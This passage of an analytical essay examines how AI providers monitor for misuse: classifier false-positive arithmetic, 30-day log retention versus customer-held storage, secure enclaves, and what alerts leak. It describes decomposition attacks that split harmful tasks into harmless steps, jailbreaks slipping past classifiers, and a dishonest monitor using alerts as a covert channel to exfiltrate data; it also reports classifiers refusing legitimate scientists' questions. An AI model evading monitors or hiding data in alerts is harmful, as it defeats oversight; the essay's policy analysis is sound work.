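In this formula, *p* is the base rate, the share of all exchanges that are harmful. TPR is the true positive rate, the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor catches, and FPR is the false positive rate. The top of the fraction represents correct flags and the bottom represents all flags.

Suppose 10 of 100 million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. On average, it will raise 9.5 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so about one flag in 5,300 will be correct.

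A further check that keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones would leave about 9 correct flags and 500 false ones. Precision would rise almost a hundredfold, but only to about 1.8%.

| Harmful exchanges in 100 million | Checks | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Monitor only | 9.5 | 50,000 | 0.019% |
| 10 | Monitor and further check | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
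| 1,000 | Monitor only | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | Monitor and further check | 903 | 500 | 64% |

The error rates in this example are realistic. The 95% is close to OpenAI's result for biology, and the 0.05% is the share of all traffic that Anthropic's system flagged. That share is nearly the same as the false positive rate when almost all traffic is harmless. Anthropic's figure already includes the effect of its larger classifier, so the further check in the example would have to be a third one.

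The base rate is made up, and the results depend heavily on it. As the last two rows show, if there were a hundred times as many harmful exchanges, most flags that survived both checks would be correct. A provider that thinks misuse is that common could publish an estimate, and the case for human review would be much stronger if the estimate held up. Automated labels can't easily establish how common misuse is, since they have the same problem. When OpenAI used them to estimate how often its models produce forbidden content, it cautioned that they may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour.

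The example also assumes, optimistically, that the further check's errors are independent of the monitor's. A vaccine researcher's question that one classifier has wrongly flagged is more likely than an average question to be wrongly flagged by the next, particularly if the same company trained both on similar data. If the further check cleared only 90% of the false flags, 5,000 would remain and the precision would be about 0.2%. Combining a probe with an ordinary classifier helps because their errors are less correlated, but Anthropic's comparison did not show that the errors are independent.

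The 95% figure may also be too high, because people who mean harm adapt to the monitor, unlike test examples. The calculation treats each exchange separately, whereas a real attacker may leave traces across many.

A better classifier could fix this, but it would need an extremely low false-positive rate. If 10 in 100 million exchanges are harmful, then for half of a single monitor's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 10 million. That rate is about 5,000 times lower than 0.05%. Just confirming it would require a test on tens of millions of exchanges known to be harmless.

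Almost everyone whose text a reviewer reads will be innocent. In the example with 10 harmful exchanges and a further check, reviewers would open 509 exchanges to find 9 harmful ones. The innocent exchanges would come disproportionately from virologists, toxicologists and security testers, whose work is often confidential. A small team could read 500 exchanges, so the workload would not protect these users' privacy. McKenzie and colleagues noted that the money saved by using probes could pay for human review, so cheaper classifiers may well lead to people reading more exchanges.

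### Blocking a request and reading it

Defenders of broad monitoring reply, with good reason, that most flags never reach a human reviewer and only leave an innocent user with a blocked or weaker answer. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, that happens once in 2,000 exchanges. A precision of 0.019% may be acceptable if the monitoring stops even a few serious attempts at misuse. It would be indefensible if every flag meant that a stranger read a private conversation.

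A mistaken block can affect a user more than it might seem. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which covers its autumn 2026 models, says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text she didn't write. If automatic switching is on, the conversation then moves to a weaker model and stays there until she changes it back. If a biology classifier stops the request before the answer begins, she also pays for the blocked request. Anthropic charges for these requests to discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked before any output, presumably because its classifiers wrongly block those more often.

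These errors also affect the same people repeatedly. In independent tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since loosened its biology classifiers, but a scientist whose everyday questions resemble an exam in her field would probably still be refused much more often than the average of one in 2,000.

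The reply is weakest where blocks feed into decisions about accounts. OpenAI may escalate an account that reaches a certain level of biological or cyber risk for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, for manual review. Repeated attempts to get prohibited help are among the signs it looks for. Counting repeated flags is sensible if each adds new evidence, but ten flags on a microbiologist's account may all result from her legitimate work, in which case they reveal little more about her intentions than one would. A provider that counted them as ten separate warnings would send the innocent users it blocks most often to human review. To avoid that, it would have to compare her flags with those of others in her field, which requires knowing her occupation.

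## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions, and who keeps the records

A provider has to keep some record of each exchange after answering it, both to count flags on an account and to find misuse that runs over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, then later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many people have innocent reasons for asking either question, but the two together may mean that someone is preparing an attack.

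Stolen accounts pose a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explained that a thief who uses a company's key to a model sends requests that look ordinary one at a time. The theft shows up as a change in how the account behaves, which a monitor can recognise only if it has a record of what was normal. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, said more generally that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something from one moment to the next.

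### What a monitor gains from several exchanges

Weak evidence adds up, which is why reading exchanges together can help with the false flags that overwhelm a monitor of single exchanges. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

odds of misuse afterwards = odds beforehand × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common a kind of request is among attackers as among everyone else. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain request is ten times as common among attackers. One such request raises the odds that the account belongs to an attacker to about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to justify any action. Three different requests with the same ratio raise the odds to about 1 in 100, and five raise them to about even.

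Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the requests are independent of one another within each type of user. A penetration tester may send all five as part of her job, in which case the last four reveal as little about her intentions as repeated flags do about a microbiologist's. A monitor that multiplied the ratios anyway would assign a higher probability that she is a criminal after each request.

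Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, tested whether a monitor can follow a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, such sequences succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. They then had a small, cheap model judge the sequence so far each time a new step arrived. With carefully written instructions, this monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases.

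That is an encouraging result for a monitor that costs little to run, but in the test it received steps that were already grouped together. A provider must first work out which of its millions of exchanges are parts of one project. Attacks were also far more common in the test than in real traffic, so the 93% is a poor guide to how many of the monitor's flags would be correct in use.

### Four kinds of record

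A provider can keep much less than the full conversation. Each reduction protects users if the records leak or a court demands them, but it also leaves the monitor with less information for detecting misuse.

| What the provider keeps | What a monitor can detect with it | What it reveals to someone who obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Any pattern in the content, including kinds of misuse that nobody was looking for at the time | Everything the user and the model wrote |
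| Summaries | Patterns in subjects and aims, if the summary includes the detail that matters | What the user talked about, possibly including health or legal trouble |
| Risk scores | Repeated or rising risk in categories the classifiers already cover | That a user's exchanges resembled a certain category of harm |
| Pseudonymous identifiers | Several accounts with one owner, or an account that suddenly behaves differently | Who used the service and when, once someone links the code to a name |

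(A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands in for a name, an account number or a payment card. Two records with the same code come from the same source, but the code alone doesn't identify the source.)

In Houze's example, a classifier might give each of the two conversations a score of 0.1 for cyberattack. Two low scores attached to the same identifier would show that one person had twice asked something slightly unusual, as thousands of programmers do every day, but not that both questions concerned the same company. A summary of each conversation would show this if it included the company's name. Only the full text would let the provider later train a better classifier and run it on the conversations it had missed.

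Scores can also be sensitive. A list of accounts with high scores for biological weapons would consist largely of virologists, and a foreign intelligence service might want it. Still, a thief would learn much less from the list than from their conversations. A sensible compromise would be to delete conversation text after a short period and keep only scores and identifiers for longer. Investigators could still see that an account had been triggering alerts for a year, but they could not check whether the alerts were correct once the text was deleted.

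### The 30-day rule and the customers who refused it

Anthropic chose to keep the full text. In March 2026, it completed an internal report on how changes to its retention policies could improve its safeguards and sent the report to its leadership. The new rule took effect on 9 June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. For these models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including when a customer uses the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Zero data retention was no longer available in any workspace that could use these models.

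Anthropic cited both misuse spread over sessions and accounts and thefts of business customers' credentials, which it said are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

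The prediction about customers was right. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Regulated firms also held back, partly because of their rules on who may see their files. A bank that lets a new company store its data also has to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and pass internal audits. These firms generally accepted that somebody should review suspicious activity but, as Help Net Security pointed out, they objected to the reviewer being someone at Anthropic.

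Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days. The omission matters because the right length depends on the harm. Thirty days of records would easily cover the attack in Anthropic's September threat report, in which criminals took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but a state weapons programme could last for years. Anthropic presumably chose a month as a compromise between detection and what customers would accept. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much more misuse would go undetected with a shorter period.

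On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across exchanges without giving the company's staff access to what customers wrote. Without naming Anthropic, the post criticized "some recent frontier-model deployments" for forcing customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Microsoft was among the early testers.

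Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successors with zero data retention for their internal business applications. Real-time classifiers still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement, for example in response to misuse.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention was essential. For nearly three months, Anthropic offered some customers its most capable public models without the stored logs it had said it needed to catch sophisticated attacks. The company could fairly reply that the eligible customers posed little risk because they were known businesses with their own security teams, although they had been equally well known in June.

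EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reported that eligible customers could use it through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's cloud to follow. OpenAI had begun rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, a Russian news report. On 25 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing a companion product, Private Inference, which uses secure hardware to isolate their data while the model is running.

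OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web observed that until the paper appeared, nobody outside the company could verify that the system traced patterns without anyone at OpenAI reading the content. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report from late November, still relied on OpenAI's product page to describe the product.

### How the two systems handle a suspicious pattern

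The two designs have come to look much alike:

| Step | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | On infrastructure the customer controls, or, in an option OpenAI was still developing in August, on OpenAI's servers in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
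| What the automated review reads | Prompts and answers from related exchanges | Prompts and answers, and possibly the model's reasoning, over a rolling window |
| What the provider receives | The category and severity of the alert | An alert and monitoring metadata, without the content |
| Who investigates | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to enforce its rules | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |
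| How a customer contests a decision | By choosing to send OpenAI relevant information | Anthropic's September announcement describes no separate appeal |

Suppose the company in Munich uses EFS. Its biologist's exchanges with Claude are stored as encrypted records in the company's cloud account. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud service occasionally runs Anthropic's software for 15 minutes to scan the stored data. If the software finds a worrying pattern in the biologist's questions over two weeks, it opens a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, a case contains its status, the category of harm and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts. The company's security staff receive the case, and Anthropic gets an alert that doesn't let it open the transcripts.

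The security staff can then ask the biologist's manager what she is working on, which would be hard for Anthropic to do. If she is working on a vaccine, they can close the case the same morning. Most flags are probably wrong, especially those about specialists, so sending them to people who know the specialist should clear many of them quickly. This may be the best feature of both designs. It also means the company doesn't have to tell Anthropic what its research is about.

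The biologist may see it differently, because her employer now learns about her flagged questions. A promise that Anthropic's staff won't look doesn't help an employee who would rather not be watched by her own firm. Anthropic says that businesses already monitor staff for insider threats and want help extending this to AI agents. EFS looks for stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents that go beyond what the user intended. Companies have good reasons to want all of these, but only some of them concern catastrophic misuse.

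It's unclear how much the security staff can read. Abdullahi reports that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation describes the stored records as in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly. Both accounts could be true if the team uses the identification numbers to find the conversations in logs that the customer keeps separately. A customer without such logs would know that its biologist had been flagged over biological weapons, but would have no easy way to find out what she had written.

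### What customer-held storage leaves exposed

Anthropic advertised EFS as giving "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This comparison overstates EFS's privacy, because a record of each exchange is stored for a month while software searches it for patterns. The Stack also noted in September that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, even if they choose where to store it.

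Software must be able to decrypt records to look for patterns in them, even when they are protected by "customer-held keys", a name that suggests only the customer can unlock the data. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, the help page for the company's general key service, explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud account and Anthropic then uses it. The cloud provider's audit log records each use, and the customer can withdraw Anthropic's permission at any time.

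This still gives the customer real protection. An Anthropic employee couldn't browse the records without a permission that the design is meant to deny, and a thief who broke into Anthropic's storage wouldn't find them there. But the customer has to trust the scanning software to look only for what Anthropic says it looks for and to send back only the alert. An audit log shows when the software used the key, but not what it did with the text afterwards.

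"Zero" retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests made through the Messages API, the standard interface to Claude. Exame reports that it doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. A bank that uploads contracts as files may therefore be leaving them with Anthropic, even if EFS covers the questions it sends through the Messages API. Willing advises buyers to ask whether a provider keeps metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts.

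### When the provider can't see the evidence

Both companies give up the ability to check a flag themselves. If OpenAI receives an alert that says "biology, high severity", it has to choose between suspending a customer who is most likely innocent and leaving a possibly dangerous account running. It can ask the customer, who may not explain. In August, Gogia said the companies differed over who holds the case file, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the file and the provider to hold only the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

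Suspensions would also be harder to appeal. An innocent customer would usually have to show OpenAI the conversations that set off the alert, which are the ones it bought zero data retention to protect. A law firm might be forbidden to show them to anyone. In the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties of such architectures. One remedy would be for a reviewer independent of both companies, under a duty of confidentiality, to read the disputed conversations and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified.

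The problem is harder when the customer itself is the wrongdoer. Sending the alert to the customer works well if a thief has stolen its credentials or an employee is misusing its account, because the company is then a victim and wants to know. But if the company is a front, or its directors have approved the work, the alert warns the suspects and nobody honest reads the transcripts. The provider could still cancel the account based on the alert alone, but it would have no evidence to assess or compare with other cases.

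How serious this is depends on which customers the companies accept. Both systems are for eligible business customers. A large American bank is unlikely to run a weapons programme, but a research institute with ties to a foreign military is more likely to, and some of the biology requests Anthropic blocked in 2026 seem to have come from state laboratories. Much of the burden therefore shifts from the monitor to whoever decides which organisations are eligible. A provider could reasonably refuse customer-held storage to an organisation it can't verify, although this would most affect small and foreign firms that have done nothing wrong.

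Splitting the records among customers also makes it harder to detect misuse that spans several of them. Software that scans the Munich company's storage can compare the accounts of that company's staff. But if an attacker used credentials stolen from the Munich company and from a hospital in Lyon, each customer's storage would contain only part of the activity, under a different key. To connect the two parts, Anthropic would have to rely on the alerts and metadata it receives from each customer, which contain much less than the pooled text it held under the 30-day rule. OpenAI names coordination across accounts as a target, but its announcement doesn't explain how the system would connect activity at two customers that each control their own storage.

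None of these objections makes the old arrangement better overall. Anthropic's reviewers could have read a front company's transcripts under the 30-day rule, but only if the company had agreed to use the model on those terms. Meanwhile, honest customers were staying away or using older models. No one can tell from the published information how many attacks either system catches. Neither company's announcements give a detection rate or false positive rate for its cross-session monitor, and the figures for single exchanges can't be used instead.

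### Consumers and the New York Times order

Neither system covers personal accounts. OpenAI's zero data retention has never applied to the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and Private Safety Processing does not change their settings. Anthropic's 30-day rule still covers consumers who use Fable 5 or its successors. If the Munich biologist asked Claude her question from her personal account at home, Anthropic would store the record on its own systems and hold the encryption keys.

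Consumers should arguably be treated differently, because a personal account has no security team to receive an alert, and alerting the customer would mean alerting the suspect. The provider could still avoid holding readable text, for example by encrypting the logs so that its staff could open only exchanges that several automated checks had flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic developed their new designs for customers that could switch providers, and individual subscribers have much less bargaining power.

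The New York Times's 2023 copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows why it matters who holds the text. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The newspaper wanted to look for signs that ChatGPT had reproduced its articles. The order covered chats that users had deleted, and it applied to people who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order prevented it from doing so for the next few months.

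The order affected consumer accounts and business customers with ordinary logging. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored conversations to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended in September 2025. Two months later, Wang ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

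That case had nothing to do with weapons, and OpenAI had not kept the chats for the newspaper to use. A provider that stores conversations only for safety monitoring can promise not to use them for anything else, but it can't promise that a court won't order it to hand them over. Anthropic allows for this in its retention rule, which makes an exception for records the law requires it to keep.

Customer-held storage changes who receives such an order. A litigant who wanted the Munich company's exchanges would normally have to demand them from the company, which knows what is in them and can argue that they are privileged. That is a considerable improvement for the company, but under EFS it now holds a month of prompts and answers that it might otherwise never have kept, and a court could order it to stop deleting them. The extra exposure is probably small for a bank that already has to archive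 its staff's messages, but it would be greater for a law firm or newsroom that had deliberately kept no record of its questions to an AI.

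## Running the monitor inside secure hardware

Customer-held storage protects records after the model has answered, but while the model is working, the text sits in readable form in the memory of a machine that the provider or a cloud company controls. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer among several customers. That operator can read the user's text and the model's weights, whatever protections the application has.

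Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the software in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should not be able to read. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is easier to use but means trusting more code. Large models also need GPUs, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the GPU's memory.

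### What happens to a question

Suppose the company in Munich uses a model that runs this way, and its biologist asks about her kidney cells.

1. A server starts an enclave and loads the model, the monitor and the software that runs them.
2. The processor measures what it has loaded by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys. The public key can go to anyone, but the private key never leaves.
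4. The processor signs an attestation, a statement that gives the fingerprint, the firmware version and the public key. The GPU supplies an attestation of its own.
5. The biologist's laptop checks that the signatures trace back to the chip makers and that the fingerprint is on its list of acceptable software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The laptop and the enclave use the public key to agree on a secret key for the session, and the laptop encrypts the question with it.
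7. The enclave decrypts the question. The model answers it and the monitor examines both.
8. The encrypted answer goes back to Munich. If the monitor has raised a flag, a short alert goes to the provider. The enclave then discards the text.

0G (2026), a company that sells computing in enclaves, describes steps 3 and 4 similarly for its own service, where the enclave also signs every answer.

Without the laptop's check, any server could pass as an enclave. But an attestation only identifies the code and doesn't establish whether the code is any good. If the approved software forwarded every question to the provider's staff, the signature would still be valid.

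### Why the monitor has to be inside too

Encryption that prevents the provider from reading users' text also prevents its safety team from checking that text for misuse. The provider could put the monitor on the user's own device, but an attacker could remove it. The provider could also analyze the text while it is still encrypted. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged that this technique did not scale to large language models, and Forough and colleagues put the slowdown from cryptographic methods at 100 to 10,000 times. The remaining option is to run the monitor inside the enclave, where the text is already readable.

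Some monitors, such as probes, have to run in the same enclave as the model because they read its internal activations, which exist only where the model is running. A larger text classifier could run in a second enclave, as long as the first enclave checked the second's attestation before sending it any data.

Tetali argued in the summary of his USENIX Security 2026 talk that this kind of infrastructure can improve safety and privacy together. He is probably right about blocking. A classifier inside an enclave can stop an answer just as it would outside one, and customers who had refused monitoring by the provider's staff might accept a classifier there. The argument is weaker for investigation, which has so far depended on people reading what the classifiers found.

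### Which private services check for misuse

The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already have versions of these systems in production. Most were first built to add AI features to phones and messaging apps, not to catch people making weapons.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* promises that only the user can access the data. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) lists the five principles behind the design: stateless computation, enforceable guarantees, no privileged runtime access, non-targetability and verifiable transparency. None of the five concerns misuse, and two would hinder a monitor. Stateless computation means that the server keeps nothing after answering, so a monitor could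 not link one conversation to the next. Non-targetability means that nobody can single out one user's requests for attack. This requires hiding whose requests they are, so a monitor could not count flags per account.

The omission is less worrying for now because the models behind services like Apple's are probably much weaker than the ones for which providers built their weapons classifiers, but this will change as phone assistants improve. The services also have modest uses. Apple's assistant mostly handles everyday tasks, Meta's Private Processing summarises unread WhatsApp messages, and Google's Private AI Compute supports features on Pixel phones. But limits on what an app offers don't necessarily limit what its model will answer. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and opened its non-public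 interfaces, which let them send the model their own queries, though they did so only to measure its performance.

Where the monitor runs matters most for OpenAI's Private Inference, because the service is meant for frontier models. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company first presented the service at its developer conference on 29 September and lists it as an alpha with an API preview. OpenAI pairs it with a misuse check called Private Safety Processing. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese technology report from IT之家, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical implementation. The monitor might run in the same enclave as the model, in a separate enclave, or on ordinary servers that briefly decrypt the text, which would undo much of the privacy that Private Inference is meant to provide.

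*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* mentions research on "confidential inference" that Anthropic published with the security firm Pattern Labs. That work is mainly about protecting customers' data and the model's weights from theft. An enclave that hides a conversation from the cloud operator also hides the model, so providers have a commercial reason to pay for the hardware.

### Speed and known weaknesses

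Running a model in an enclave seems to slow it only slightly. Phala, a company that sells this kind of computing, tested Nvidia's H100 and found a slowdown below about 7% for most ordinary language-model requests and close to zero for the largest models and longest texts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the CPU and the GPU. The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest design. Forough and colleagues still count GPU overhead at the scale of large language models among the field's open problems, so the figure may not carry over to a frontier model spread across many GPUs.

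The supply of suitable machines may be a tighter limit than their speed. According to IT之家, the OpenAI employee who leads Private Inference said the company was still acquiring confidential-computing capacity in order to expand.

Security is a bigger worry than speed. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server places a cheap device between the processor and its memory chips and records the traffic. The researchers used it to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Someone who has such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave, and the researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's GPU protection. Intel and AMD do not promise that these products will prevent physical attacks. StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that researchers disclosed in January 2026, can be exploited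 without physical access. It let a malicious operator interfere with software inside a protected virtual machine until AMD supplied fixes.

A software fix helps only if users can tell which machines have it. An attestation can include the firmware version and patch level, so a client can refuse to connect to an unpatched server. This check doesn't protect against an attacker with a stolen signing key, who can forge an attestation showing whatever patch level the client requires.

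0G nevertheless advertises that its design makes unauthorised access "physically impossible". Its service runs on Intel TDX and Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The machines in its network belong to outside operators, who have the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

Some information also leaks without a break-in. A language model produces its answer a piece at a time, so the timing and size of the encrypted pieces can give clues about the answer's subject. Forough and colleagues list this as another unsolved problem.

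### Who must still be trusted

The first party the user has to trust is the chip maker, which creates the keys that sign attestations. A government that could compel it to sign a false attestation could defeat every check on the user's side. The Munich company therefore has to trust American firms even if the server is in Frankfurt.

The cloud operator matters less than in an ordinary data centre, but it still controls the building. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the company's first move into other firms' data centres, on Google's cloud with Nvidia GPUs, with precautions well suited to this risk. According to Help Net Security, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. At least two separate roots of trust from independent vendors must attest to any component that could be used to steal user data. An attacker who had extracted one Intel key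 would therefore also need a second vendor's signature and a machine listed on the ledger. This makes fraud much harder, though it doesn't help against someone who tampers with a listed machine.

Customers still have to trust whoever writes the software that runs in the enclave. If OpenAI writes it, the enclave protects customers from the cloud company and from OpenAI's own staff, provided that the software does what OpenAI says. Apple publishes its production builds so that researchers can look for discrepancies, and Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers rewards to those who break the system's privacy guarantees. But Apple alone decides which software its devices will accept, so outsiders may be able to detect a bad version but cannot block it.

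An enclave also protects only what stays inside it. If the biologist asks the model to search the web, her search terms go to a search engine that has given no guarantees. The same applies to outside databases and other AI agents. An enclave therefore works well for a single question and answer, but much less well for an agent that uses other companies' services for hours.

### Appeals, incidents and updates

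The difficulties that Tetali listed are routine parts of running a monitor that become awkward once nobody at the provider can read the text.

An appeal depends on what the customer chooses to show OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* said in August that there were few details on how the system would handle false positives. One gap is that if the Munich company sends OpenAI a harmless conversation about kidney cells, OpenAI can't tell whether it is the one that raised the alert. The enclave could solve this by signing a fingerprint of each flagged exchange and attaching it to the alert. OpenAI would then compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of whatever the company sent. 0G's signatures on answers are already close to this, but a signature for appeals would also have to cover the question.

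A customer that can't show its text to anyone could ask for an automated second opinion. The customer would release the exchange to another enclave running a stronger model, which would return only "upheld" or "cleared", and no person would read the text. The second model should come from a different company so that it is less likely to repeat the first model's mistake.

Apple's design makes failures harder to debug. Engineers normally look at the requests that made a service fail, but Willison (2024) noted that Apple's engineers cannot access user data even when they are logged in to a machine to debug an outage. Apple also filters the logs that leave each machine. Engineers therefore have to reproduce the fault with invented requests, which may take much longer if only an unusual request triggers it.

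A monitor failure is worse because it may go unnoticed. If a new jailbreak gets past the biology classifier, there is no alert, and the provider has no stored text to search. It would have to learn of the jailbreak from paid testers or hacker forums, then retrain the classifier on invented examples, as Anthropic already does. If the customer keeps its own records, the provider could send the new classifier into an enclave to re-examine them. Without those records, past attacks would stay undiscovered.

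An emergency key could restore access. The provider might split it among several parties, such as the company, a court-appointed reviewer and the customer, so that none of them could use it alone. But customers would then again be relying on people to refuse improper requests, and a court could order those people to cooperate. A provider that wants to tell customers it has nothing to hand over can't keep such a key.

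Users must rely on the code's author again whenever the monitor is updated, because every change alters its fingerprint and their devices must be set to accept the new one. Apple publishes an image of each production build of PCC. A monitor's classifiers are poorly suited to being published this way, because an attacker who downloaded one could privately test attempts against it until something got through.

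A provider could publish the surrounding program but keep the classifier in a separate file that it signs. The attestation would then prove only that the enclave is running some classifier the provider approved. The provider could replace a weapons classifier with one that looks for trade-union organising, and the laptop could not detect the swap. Including the classifier's fingerprint in the attestation would at least reveal that the classifier had changed, and an auditor could examine the file under a duty of confidentiality. Urgent fixes would then have to wait for the auditor or be released first and reviewed afterwards. I expect most providers would insist on releasing first, and they would have a good case when a jailbreak is already in circulation.

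### How much an alert gives away

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many categories and levels of severity its alerts can show, but the leakage is easy to work out for a plausible system. Suppose there are four categories (biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological, and cyber) and three levels of severity. Each exchange then has 13 possible results: one of twelve alerts, or none. The most that one result can carry is

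log₂(4 × 3 + 1) ≈ 3.7 bits

A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. On average an alert system reveals far less than the maximum, because the result is nearly always "none". If a share *q* of exchanges raises an alert and all twelve alerts are equally common, the average is

−(1 − q) log₂(1 − q) − q log₂(q / 12)

If *q* is 0.05%, the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, this comes to 0.008 bits per exchange. A company that sends 10,000 requests a day would reveal about 80 bits a day, equivalent to ten characters of ordinary text, which is too little for anyone to reconstruct its conversations.

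The alerts could still reveal what the company does. Suppose 1% of customers work on infectious diseases, and their exchanges raise biology alerts 50 times as often as other customers' do. If all customers send equally many requests, the chance that a randomly chosen exchange came from one of these customers rises from 1% to about 34% once we know it raised a biology alert. A second independent alert from the same customer raises the chance to about 96%. Alerts can therefore be strong evidence that a customer is a microbiologist even if they reveal little about her intentions. If a drug company's biology alerts begin in March and stop in September, a rival with access to them could also guess when a confidential project started and ended.

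Other signals can reveal as much as the alert does. If a classifier reroutes a request to a weaker model, as with Claude Fable 5, whoever directs traffic between the enclaves would see the switch. If the provider charges for blocked biology requests but not for blocked cyber ones, as Anthropic does, the bill also shows which kind was blocked.

All of this assumes an honest monitor. A dishonest one could use its alerts as a code and send close to 3.7 bits with every exchange, more than 450 times the honest average. A random 16-character password made of letters and digits contains about 95 bits, so 26 exchanges would be enough to smuggle it out. For the company with 10,000 requests a day, the limits look like this:

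| How alerts leave the enclave | Information per day | Same amount as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Honest monitor, immediately | About 80 bits | 10 characters |
| Dishonest monitor, immediately | Up to 37,000 bits | 4,600 characters |
| Any monitor, one result at a fixed hour | Up to 3.7 bits | Less than one character |

OpenAI's design also sends alerts to the customer, who would notice thousands of alerts a day but might overlook two dozen. With a daily limit, enforced by code outside the classifier, stealing that password would take 26 days instead of 26 exchanges.

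The same limit would delay real warnings. An alert held until midnight would have been useless to the victim of the three-hour cloud takeover described in Anthropic's September report. A provider could allow a handful of immediate alerts a month for the most severe cyber cases and hold the rest for the daily report, since an alert about a weapons project that runs for months could wait a day.

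## Screening encrypted content with cryptography

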